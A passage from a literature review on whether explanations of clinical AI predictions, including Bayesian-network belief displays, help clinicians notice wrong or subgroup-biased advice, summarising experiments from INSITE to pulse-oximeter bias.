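*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) tested a more elaborate display called INSITE, which explains the output of a Bayesian network. This kind of model stores how the probability of each disease or finding depends on others and updates all the probabilities by Bayes' rule. INSITE showed which finding had the most influence, which findings moved the probability the other way, and the intermediate steps through which each one affected the diagnosis.

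Suermondt and Cooper expected users to want an explanation when a conclusion surprised them. They gave four possible reasons for surprise: there are too many findings to weigh at once, the findings conflict, the user doesn't know how a finding relates to the disease, or the user disagrees with the people who built the model. The model is likely to be wrong only in the last case.

The network in the study, ALARM, calculated the probability of various emergencies during anaesthesia from the readings on the patient's monitors. Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each assessed ten written cases. They first gave their own diagnosis, then consulted ALARM, then answered again. For half of the cases they could also open INSITE's explanations. This gave 65 readings with explanations and 65 without:

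| After consulting the computer | ALARM alone | ALARM with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| Became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| Rated the model worse than "captures essence" | 14 | 24 |
| Rated the model better than "captures essence" | 9 | 11 |

The drop in new wrong diagnoses is the study's main result. The published p-value of 0.03 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.06. Both tests assume the 130 readings are independent, but only 13 people made them. If one or two people added most of the seven wrong diagnoses, the evidence for a benefit is weaker than either p-value suggests.

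An anaesthesiologist who had not worked on either program judged the changes in confidence by looking at what participants planned to do next. A cruder measure, based on which of four types of action participants chose, showed no significant difference.

Users' ratings of the model are the most relevant result for ACTMED, because users who saw more of the model's reasoning criticised it more often. Suermondt and Cooper call this difference significant at p = 0.10, but the usual threshold is 0.05. Users also rated the model better than "captures essence" in slightly more readings with explanations than without, so the explanations may have made opinions more varied as well as more critical.

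They suggest that the explanations revealed how many alternative diagnoses ALARM left out. A belief display might expose a gap in the same way. If body mass index never appeared in a model's list of evidence about heart failure, a cardiologist could suspect that the model was misreading BNP in obese patients. This useful suspicion about a group would come from the missing item rather than from the size of any belief shift.

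### Removing one finding at a time

INSITE measured a finding's influence by deleting it and recalculating the probability. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster version for emergency departments, where nobody has time to adjust settings. The paper's network predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in badly injured patients.

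They illustrate the method with six invented findings that together raise a probability from 9.7% to 20%. The method deletes each one in turn and measures how far the probability moves, using the Hellinger distance. For two probabilities p and q of a disease, this is

H = √{½ × [(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))²]}

It runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for the example:

| Deleted finding | Probability without it | Distance from 20% | Place in the explanation |
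|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 11% | 0.089 | Evidence for |
| Third | 27% | 0.058 | Evidence against |
| Sixth | 26% | 0.050 | Evidence against |
| Second | 15% | 0.047 | Left out |
| First | 19% | 0.009 | Left out |
| Fifth | 21% | 0.009 | Left out |

The method shows only the findings that pass a threshold, which starts high and is lowered until at least half of them pass. The first threshold is the distance between the patient's final probability and a point halfway back to the starting probability, here 0.048. Three findings pass it, so the method doesn't lower it further. The second finding just misses, although the patient's probability would be 15% without it. If the model gave that finding the wrong weight in some group of patients, the clinician would not see the error in the explanation.

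Deleting findings one at a time can also hide important evidence. If either of two findings alone is enough to produce the model's conclusion, deleting one changes nothing, so neither looks important. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but accept it to save time, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of findings.

The clinician sees the result as text. In one example, the patient's risk is 11%, slightly above the average for trauma patients. The text lists four factors that raise the risk and marks three of them "very important": fluids given before hospital, a very low level of consciousness, and blood in the chest. It then lists three that lower the risk, including a lactate level of 0.9. A clinician can check the direction and order of these effects, but not how far each one moved the probability, which a row of percentages would show.

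Sixteen experienced clinicians tested the explanations on ten real trauma cases. As in the INSITE study, they assessed each case first without the computer and then with it, and saw explanations for half the cases and only the prediction for the rest.

The explanations did not significantly change the clinicians' trust in the model (p = 0.82). For patients who had coagulopathy, the clinicians estimated a higher risk when they saw an explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.048). For patients who did not have it, Kyrimi and colleagues found no significant evidence that the explanations lowered the estimates (p = 0.98). If that test was one-sided, as its description suggests, the high p-value means that estimates tended to be higher with explanations for these patients too, so the explanations may have raised estimates whether or not the patient had coagulopathy.

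The clinicians' planned actions stayed the same in every case. Kyrimi and colleagues point out that the first steps in treating a trauma patient are fairly standard, and that the clinicians were experienced and mostly saw cases that matched their expectations.

The study also measured how closely the explanations matched the clinicians' own reasoning. In 71% of responses, the explanation included at least half of the factors that the clinician had called important. But the measure did not penalize factors that only the model used, which are the ones to examine for bias. A model that relied on an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's ethnicity, could therefore get a perfect score for similarity.

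Some of the clinicians' written comments were closer to what ACTMED's developers intended. One clinician objected to how the model handled a single test result, asking whether a lactate of 4.5 really counted against coagulopathy if 4.6 would count for it. Another had expected a higher prediction.

### Only cases the model got right

Both studies left out cases where the model was wrong, which matter most for ACTMED's claim. Suermondt and Cooper checked beforehand that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in all ten of their cases. Kyrimi and colleagues used only patients whom their model had classified correctly. Neither study could therefore test whether explanations help clinicians detect a wrong prediction.

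Suermondt and Cooper used only cases that the computer got right, so as not to mislead the participants. They recognised that participants could therefore improve simply by agreeing with the computer more.

They think the explanations worked because users who had disagreed with ALARM found its probabilities more credible once they understood them. The same effect could be harmful when the model is wrong. Suppose a model underestimates heart disease in women, and a doctor rightly doubts its low figure for a female patient. After seeing a clear list of the evidence against heart disease, the doctor could come to accept that figure.

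The first question Suermondt and Cooper left for later research was whether explaining a misleading conclusion gives users false confidence or helps them reject it. The clinician review of ACTMED by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues did not answer that question either.

### Later studies with clinicians

Kyrimi and colleagues described their study as a pilot for a larger trial. Kyrimi's *Publications* page at Queen Mary University of London lists later papers on what makes a good explanation and on evaluating explanations, but no title describing such a trial.

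A field study from the same research group did include the model's mistakes. *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, 2025) tested a Bayesian network for coagulopathy at two air ambulance sites in southern England. Fifty-one expert clinicians made 184 assessments of 135 real patients, 26 of whom developed the condition. Given one patient who developed it and one who did not, the network gave the first a higher risk 87% of the time and the clinicians 83% of the time. This difference was not statistically significant, but the network's probabilities were better calibrated than the clinicians'.

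Marsden and colleagues cautiously report "potential for improvement" in the clinicians' predictions when the clinicians saw the network's output. This comparison tests the output as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of showing how evidence moved the risk. The study was also too small to examine subgroup bias. About 34 of the patients were women, and at the overall rate only six or seven of them would have had coagulopathy.

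In *Presenting predictions and performance of probabilistic models for clinical decision support*, Alptekin, Wohlgemut and colleagues (2025) showed 25 trauma clinicians a coagulopathy prediction for each of three patients, as a bar chart, a gauge or an icon array (a grid of small figures). For the borderline patient, the clinicians judged the risk differently depending on the type of chart. Some objections to a belief display may therefore be about how it looks.

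### A display that suggests the next test

Most of these explanations covered all the findings at once. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents SepsisLab, a system designed for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SepsisLab is closer to ACTMED because it follows the patient's risk over time and recommends tests. A line graph shows the patient's risk so far and for the next four hours, with a shaded band for the model's uncertainty. Beside the graph is a list of the five missing laboratory tests that would reduce this uncertainty most. ACTMED's developers decided against selecting tests this way. When a clinician selects a test, a second line shows how its result might change the prediction.

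Five doctors and a nurse, all from one hospital, tried the prototype on ten patient records, five with sepsis and five without. They thought aloud as they used it, then answered questions. All six liked the graph and the test suggestions, and some said the previews helped them understand the model. One warned against showing too much at once.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the clinicians' diagnoses improved. They selected the records by diagnosis, not by whether the model was right, so they did not count any errors it made. Their display is similar to the ACTMED paper's, but their position on bias is almost the opposite. They write that their approach does not yet address biases in the algorithm, and that human experts must reduce these through rigorous testing and evaluation.

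Their interviews also give some evidence on whether clinicians would look at explanations at all, another question that Suermondt and Cooper left open. The hospital already had a commercial sepsis score, and its software could show how much each factor contributed. Only one of the six clinicians knew about this feature, because it was hidden deep in the interface. Another said he just looked at the colour of the score and then relied on his own routine. A belief display can reveal errors only to people who open it, and these clinicians had largely stopped paying attention to the score it would have explained.

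### Understanding an explanation and going beyond it

Clinicians have to understand a belief display before they can disagree with it. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, 2025) tested understanding with 124 members of the public. Most had little or no experience of Bayesian networks, but all had passed a short test on a simpler network.

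One of the networks was about an invented skin condition called Dermascare. Peeling skin is evidence for it, but that evidence is much weaker if the patient also has a mutation that causes peeling. Participants saw the network with a written explanation of each finding's effect, with coloured and animated diagrams, with both, or with neither.

The explanations raised the share of correct answers by 21 to 51 percentage points over the plain network on questions about how much a finding contributed, by what route, and how one finding changed the effect of another. For some types of question, text and diagrams together worked better than one alone.

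Participants could read most of those answers directly from the explanation. Other questions required a further step, such as predicting how a finding that the explanation did not cover would affect the probability. On these questions, Nyberg and colleagues found no significant benefit from any of the explanations, which they attributed to the limited training.

Noticing an error also requires looking beyond what the display shows. The experiment did not test this directly, because it treated the network as correct and marked answers against it. Clinicians would also bring existing medical knowledge, whereas nobody could have prior knowledge of Dermascare.

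Better understanding may also increase trust. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025) reports a user study in which adding structured explanations to predictions significantly improved non-experts' understanding and trust. Kyrimi and colleagues found no such increase in trust among experienced clinicians, who may be harder to persuade.

### When half of the predictions are wrong

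In the best test of error detection with this kind of display, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024, *Towards the New XAI*) asked 302 members of the public whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of the houses, and participants did not know which.

The experiment tested Miller's idea of evaluative AI, in which the computer gives people evidence for and against each possible answer but does not necessarily recommend one. Everyone saw six facts about the house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. One group also saw the model's answer and the weight of evidence that each fact gave for or against it. A second group saw the same weights without the answer. The third group saw the weights for all three price ranges, also without the answer.

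Le and colleagues report how often people followed wrong predictions and departed from right ones. Their figures also show how well each group told the two apart:

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
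| Difference | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |

The second group followed fewer wrong predictions than the first, but mainly because it agreed with the model less often overall. Only the third group was much better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. It took no longer than the others, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better.

This is encouraging for belief displays, but ACTMED's display is more like the first group's, since it shows the evidence alongside the model's conclusion. People in that group accepted almost three-quarters of the wrong predictions. A system that compares several diseases could naturally show the evidence for every possible answer, but ACTMED considers one disease at a time, so it has no rival diagnosis to show evidence for.

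The third group also departed from the model's right answers more often, and how much that matters depends on how often the model is wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, showing the evidence for all three prices would prevent about two acceptances of a wrong answer per 100 predictions, compared with showing the model's answer, but would cause about six departures from a right one. The two effects would balance if about a quarter of the predictions were wrong. In medicine, showing the evidence might still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong "healthy" does more harm than ordering an unnecessary test.

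Le and colleagues repeated the task with 95 new participants, who explained each choice in writing, to learn how people used the evidence. One participant who had seen the model's answer rejected it because the house was very old, a fact "overlooked by the model". A belief display could similarly help a clinician object to a diagnostic model.

But people who saw the evidence for all three prices relied more on it and less on their own knowledge. This worked well when the evidence was mixed, because they could see that the model was unsure. It failed for one house that had sold for a high price. All of the model's evidence favoured "medium", with strong evidence against "high", and every participant chose "medium".

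A medical model trained on records in which doctors had missed heart disease in women could produce equally one-sided evidence that a woman was healthy. The clinician would see no conflicting evidence on the screen, and would have to remember that heart disease can be missed in women.

Le and colleagues tested whether participants could notice individual errors, but did not ask them whether the errors had anything in common, for example whether the model undervalued old houses. Even if asked, participants would have had little chance of establishing such a pattern from only six errors among 12 houses.

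Le and colleagues expect experts to use this kind of evidence differently from the public. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against each diagnosis in images of possible skin cancer, which researchers could use to test this expectation with dermatologists. Le and colleagues give the example of a model that treats dense hair on the skin as strong evidence for a diagnosis. A dermatologist who sees that weight might recognize the error from a single image and ignore that evidence.

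## Experiments that gave clinicians biased or wrong AI advice

The INSITE and coagulopathy experiments used only cases that the model got right. In other experiments, researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice, and in some of these the advice was wrong for a particular group of patients. None of these experiments showed clinicians how each test result changed a probability, so they test ACTMED's claim only indirectly. But they show how often clinicians reject bad advice and whether an explanation helps them reject it.

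### A model biased by age

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the most relevant experiment, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. For each patient, they read the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

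Each clinician assessed nine cases, eight of which are relevant here. Two had no AI advice, to measure baseline accuracy. The other six included a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of these, and the researchers had made it systematically biased in the other three. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians saw each prediction alongside a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

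Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far the advice moved it, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to biased advice, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true effect could be a small harm or a useful benefit, since the upper limit of 7.2 points is nearly two-thirds of the loss. The heatmaps are very unlikely to have recovered the whole loss.

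The explanations contained a strong clue that the "pneumonia" model was flawed. The researchers had trained it to predict age, so the explanations highlighted the collarbones and other bones, whose density changes with age. A clinician would expect a pneumonia model's explanations to highlight the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. ACTMED's developers hope for something similar, but they would use a belief display, which shows how far a finding moved a probability, rather than a heatmap, which shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction. A clinician using the heatmap had to work out that bright bones stood for age, and then that age was driving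 the prediction.

A belief display could make this error much easier to see. If age entered as a separate step and raised the probability of pneumonia from 20% to 75%, the clinician would see the model treating age like a test result with a likelihood ratio of 12, which few doctors would accept. But ACTMED's first probability already includes age, so its display would start at 75%, which might look reasonable for a very ill 84-year-old.

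The experiment measured whether clinicians diagnosed each patient correctly, which is only an indirect measure of whether they noticed that the model was wrong. A clinician who rejected the model's diagnosis of pneumonia may just have been confident that the patient had heart failure. The experiment did not measure whether clinicians recognised that the errors affected a particular group of patients. Each clinician saw three biased cases, which gave them little chance of tracing the errors to age.

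### Explanations closer to a belief display

CORONET, a tool for cancer patients with Covid, explains its advice in a way more like ACTMED's. It recommends admitting a patient to hospital or sending them home, and draws a bar for each input, such as a blood result. Each bar's length shows how much that input contributed to the recommendation, and its colour shows in which direction. All the bars appear together, so the user cannot watch the score change from one result to the next.

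Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 health professionals to decide about ten invented patients. They saw CORONET's recommendation and score for every patient, but the explanation only for the last five. The researchers designed one patient in each set of five so that CORONET would wrongly recommend discharge. Both patients needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. CORONET predicts only how severe the Covid will be, so it does not take chemotherapy into account.

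Fifteen of the 23 participants wrongly discharged the patient shown without an explanation, and 11 wrongly discharged a different patient shown with one. When CORONET was right, about 88% of their decisions were correct. The explanation may have prevented a few errors, but everyone saw the two patients in the same order, and the second patient may have been easier or the participants may have become more careful.

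Participants who agreed with CORONET took a median of 48 seconds per patient without explanations and 38 seconds with them. Practice could explain some of the difference, but Wysocki and colleagues also suspect that participants used the bars only to look for confirmation. Thirteen of the 23 participants said the explanations had not changed their understanding of when and why CORONET makes mistakes, and four said they understood this less well than before.

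In both cases where CORONET was wrong, the bars could have been accurate even though the recommendation was dangerous, because the error came from what CORONET left out. To catch it, a clinician had to notice that nothing on the screen accounted for the chemotherapy. Because the two errors had the same cause, the researchers could have asked participants whether they saw that CORONET gives wrong advice for patients with complications of cancer treatment. Instead, the researchers measured only whether participants overrode the advice for each patient.

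In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong explanations, using a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The system lists the ten factors that most affected the dose, with the direction and size of each effect. In the main experiment, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared these with doses chosen by experts. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 units when the clinicians saw the recommended dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant on its own. The clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

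In ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the factors and their effects, so that a high blood glucose could appear as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations was medically plausible. The clinicians still saw the system's real dose recommendation, and nobody told them that the explanations were nonsense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all among the four junior clinicians.

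The measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician could have scored worse either by believing a faulty explanation or by seeing through it and becoming less confident. To measure whether clinicians noticed the faulty explanations, the researchers would have had to ask them which explanations they thought were wrong. The experiment concerned individual patients and had no group-specific error. It does show that a bad explanation can keep clinicians from using advice that they would have used well without it, which matters for ACTMED if its belief shifts break Bayes' rule.

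Few experiments of this kind exist for medical images, the field with most of the research on explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies where they made things worse, clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time even when it was deliberately wrong.

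Both of the successful studies used explanations designed to make clinicians think again. One presented contrasting explanations, similar to the display Le and colleagues tested, which showed evidence for all three house prices. Most studies in the review were small, with a median of ten clinicians, so six results are weak evidence for choosing a design, but they are a good reason not to treat higher trust as a sign of safety.

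### People who notice errors and follow them anyway

The experiments so far mostly infer from participants' final decisions whether they noticed an error. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants directly. Their participants were psychology students and online volunteers, not clinicians, and both the disease and the AI were fictitious.

Participants saw images of "tissue" made of dark and light cells and learned a simple rule, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones came from a sick patient. The AI's label appeared above the image and was right for every kind of sample except one. When 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light, the AI always labeled the patient sick, although the patient was healthy according to the rule. This error is a simple form of subgroup bias, and participants had all the information they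 needed to detect it.

In the first experiment, people with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples on which it was wrong, compared with 0.7 for people without it. Two further experiments tested what happened when the AI's help ended or began halfway through. These are the error rates on the same kind of sample:

| Order of work | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
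| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the biased AI kept making its errors after it was removed. Practising alone first didn't prevent these errors. The group that did so went from a 7% error rate to 37% when they began using the AI. On other kinds of sample, almost nobody made mistakes in any condition.

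In the second experiment, 58% of the people who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81% of participants in the third. Many still followed the advice, so noticing that a system sometimes makes mistakes is evidently not enough to stop people from relying on it. These participants may not have noticed which samples it got wrong. Vicente and Matute asked whether the AI had made errors but not whether the errors had anything in common, so they did not measure whether anyone recognised which group the errors affected.

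The errors may have persisted because people had learned the AI's bias, or because they needed time to return to looking carefully. Results with new samples that were half dark and half light support the first explanation. The rule gave no answer for these samples, and people who had used the AI classified more of them in the direction of its bias (2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2 in the other group).

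Clinicians have far more knowledge to help them resist the effect, and they care more about a diagnosis than volunteers do about a coloured grid. But if the effect does occur in medicine, long use of a biased display could change clinicians' own sense of how much a result should raise or lower a probability, making them less able to notice the display's errors.

### When clinicians and the model make the same mistake

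Clinicians can also make the same errors as a model without having learned them from it, as a randomised trial of AI for lung pathology shows. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, assess 658 cases twice, once with the AI's prediction and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%.

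The displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it, because in 81 of them the same pathologist had also been wrong about the case without the AI. In the other 12, the AI's advice had changed a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one.

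Working alone, the pathologists were wrong in 17% of readings across all the cases. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have been wrong in about 20 of these 120 readings, but they were wrong in at least 81. They tended to misread the same samples as the AI. Because eight people read each case, the 120 readings come from only about 15 cases, and the proportion could easily differ in another set.

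The 12 changed diagnoses are also a reason for concern. If the pathologists working without the AI were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings, they were right in at most 39. The wrong prediction therefore changed at least 31% of the correct diagnoses it contradicted. This did little harm overall because the AI was rarely wrong, and 477 readings changed from incorrect to correct. The balance of harm and benefit could be quite different for a group of patients in which the AI was wrong more often. Guo and colleagues measured whether pathologists overrode errors in individual cases and did not compare groups of patients.

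A clinician and a model can make the same errors, so their agreement is poor evidence that the model is fair. Suppose a doctor and a model both miss the same 30 of every 100 women with heart failure and the same 10 of every 100 men with it. They agree about all of these patients, yet they miss the disease three times as often in women. Agreement between clinicians has the same weakness if they all use the same AI. In the pathology trial, agreement between pathologists rose from 0.55 to 0.76 when they had the AI, on a standard scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is good when the AI is right, but a second pathologist who uses the same AI is a less independent check on the first.

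Doctors and models can come to share an error about a particular group, as in the diagnosis of skin disease. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) gave images of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, among others. The doctors could name up to three possible diseases. Dermatologists included the right one 38% of the time and primary care doctors 19%. Before seeing any AI advice, participants were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

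The gap was much larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' first-choice diagnosis was correct 20 percentage points less often on dark skin for Lyme disease, and 18 points less often for atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema. They also referred patients with dark skin for biopsy less often when the image showed a rare, potentially life-threatening skin lymphoma. Among primary care doctors who said that most or all of their patients were white, the gap was seven points.

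Groh and colleagues point out that dark skin is under-represented in dermatology textbooks, specialist training and the data used to train algorithms. A doctor who has seen few examples of Lyme disease on dark skin is poorly equipped to notice when a model trained on few examples misses it. Similarly, doctors who under-diagnose heart failure in women would find it normal if a model trained on their records gave women low probabilities of the disease.

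This is another reason to be cautious about the 94.5% approval that five clinicians and students gave ACTMED's decisions. Reviewers who share a model's bias would approve its biased steps as readily as its correct ones.

### Fair advice can leave the gap in place

Even unbiased advice can widen the differences in doctors' accuracy between groups of patients. Groh and colleagues showed the doctors predictions from an AI that was about equally accurate on all skin tones. Some doctors saw a real model, whose leading prediction was right 47% of the time, and others saw an artificially improved version that was right 84% of the time. The advice increased the accuracy of both dermatologists and primary care doctors by more than a third, but it widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin among the primary care doctors.

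The model would have passed a subgroup audit of its predictions alone. The disparity grew when doctors used its advice, perhaps because they accepted or rejected it differently depending on the patient's skin tone. An audit that compares the doctors' final diagnoses across groups would detect this.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found a gap that stayed the same. Each of 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. For half of them the actor was a white man and for the other half a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk, urgency and treatment, then saw or asked for GPT-4's advice and could change their answers:

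| Patient in the video | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% correct | 65% correct |
| Black woman | 63% correct | 80% correct |

Both groups of physicians improved by 18 points, so the gap hardly changed. It favoured the Black woman, unlike in an earlier study that used the same videos. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have taken more care because a researcher was watching them.

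GPT-4's suggestions did not vary with the stated race or sex when the researchers repeated their questions, so the physicians had no biased advice to detect. The trial had only 25 physicians per group and a single case, so it could also have missed a moderate difference in improvement. Each physician saw only one of the two patients, so none could have compared GPT-4's advice for both.

These two experiments suggest that patients may still receive unequal diagnoses even if a hospital removes all the subgroup bias from a model. Neither measured whether doctors noticed or corrected a model's bias.

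### Instructions and descriptions

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with biased advice that measured the difference in how participants treated two groups of people. The 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians each read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis line about men with mental health emergencies. They chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

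Some participants had no AI. Others had advice from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. They needed only 2,000 short example sentences to make it consistently biased. The advice took the form of either an instruction to call the police or a flag saying that the call carried a risk of violence. The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians, where 1 means that they called the police equally often for both groups:

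| Comparison | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men and white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men and men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

Only the two figures for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1. The clinicians treated the groups about equally when deciding alone, but the instructions introduced a disparity, which did not appear with flags. The published confidence intervals imply that the difference between instructions and flags is fairly clear for religion (p ≈ 0.03) but could be due to chance for race (p ≈ 0.25).

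Clinicians still tended to follow flags from an unbiased version of the model, though less closely than instructions, so the flags did not work simply by being easy to ignore. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased version recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians may have corrected for the bias without recognising it. Nobody asked them whether the model treated Black or Muslim men differently, so the experiment tested whether their decisions were free of the model's bias but not whether they recognised that bias.

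ACTMED gives both kinds of advice. Its disease probability resembles the flag, because it describes the patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Its choice of the next test is closer to an instruction. These results suggest that clinicians might question a biased probability more readily than a biased test recommendation. If ACTMED left out a test, they would have to override its recommendation to see the result.

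Descriptive advice can still mislead clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) showed clinicians a score from 0 to 100 for each possible disease, with no instructions about treatment. Wrong scores lowered the accuracy of the clinicians' treatment decisions from 62% to 50%.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

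That experiment tested whether hiding wrong predictions would solve the problem. It involved 259 clinicians and 45 real cases of respiratory failure, again with pneumonia, heart failure and COPD as the possible causes. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the model was usually wrong about at least one disease. One group of clinicians saw all of the model's scores. For the other group, the system replaced the unreliable scores with a message that the model "defers to you".

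These are the results for the diseases on which the model was usually wrong:

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a disease the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a disease the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians still missed as much disease as when they saw the wrong scores, and significantly more than without AI. Overall accuracy partly recovered and did not differ significantly from the 62% without AI.

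Withheld scores apparently influenced the clinicians, even though everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that a withheld score meant the patient might or might not have the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read a withheld score as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily. Missed disease rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with such tools may not explain the difference.

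When ACTMED stops recommending tests, clinicians could similarly take this as a sign that the patient is healthy. This would be false reassurance for a group whose starting probability is too low.

The system found the errors for clinicians by using patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so the experiment did not test whether clinicians notice errors themselves. No system could do this for a new patient, but a hospital could do something comparable for a whole group. If a subgroup audit showed that a model was unreliable for women with suspected heart failure, hiding its predictions for those women would be an obvious correction. If clinicians then behaved as they did in this experiment, they would leave about 11 more of every 100 women with heart failure untreated than if the hospital had never introduced the model.

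## How subgroup errors have been found in practice

Researchers planted the errors in the experiments and knew where they were, but in ordinary practice somebody has to discover them. The best example of doctors doing so involves the pulse oximeter, which is a device rather than an AI model.

### Pulse oximeters and blood tests

In spring 2020, Michael Sjoding, a lung and intensive care specialist at the University of Michigan, was treating patients with severe Covid. His hometown newspaper, the Salem Reporter, reports that his hospital took in Black patients from overcrowded hospitals in Detroit. Malcom writes in *Racially Biased Oxygen Readings Could Be Putting Patients at Risk* that Sjoding and his colleagues kept noticing a mismatch between oximeter readings and the results of arterial blood gas tests, which measure oxygen directly in blood from an artery.

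They then compared the two measurements in hospital records. The Michigan sample had 10,789 pairs of readings from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients, taken between January and July 2020 (HealthDay, *Pulse Oximeter Readings May Be Inaccurate in Black Patients*, 2021). When the oximeter read 92 to 96%, a range doctors usually find reassuring, the blood test showed less than 88% in 12% of readings from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. Most doctors would intervene at that level. In a second set of records from many hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in December 2020, less than a year after the doctors noticed the mismatches.

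Bedside observations prompted this study, which makes it the strongest evidence that clinicians can detect subgroup errors. But the doctors also had a blood test that measured oxygen saturation. Without it, they could not have told that an oximeter reading of 94% was wrong when the true figure was 86%.

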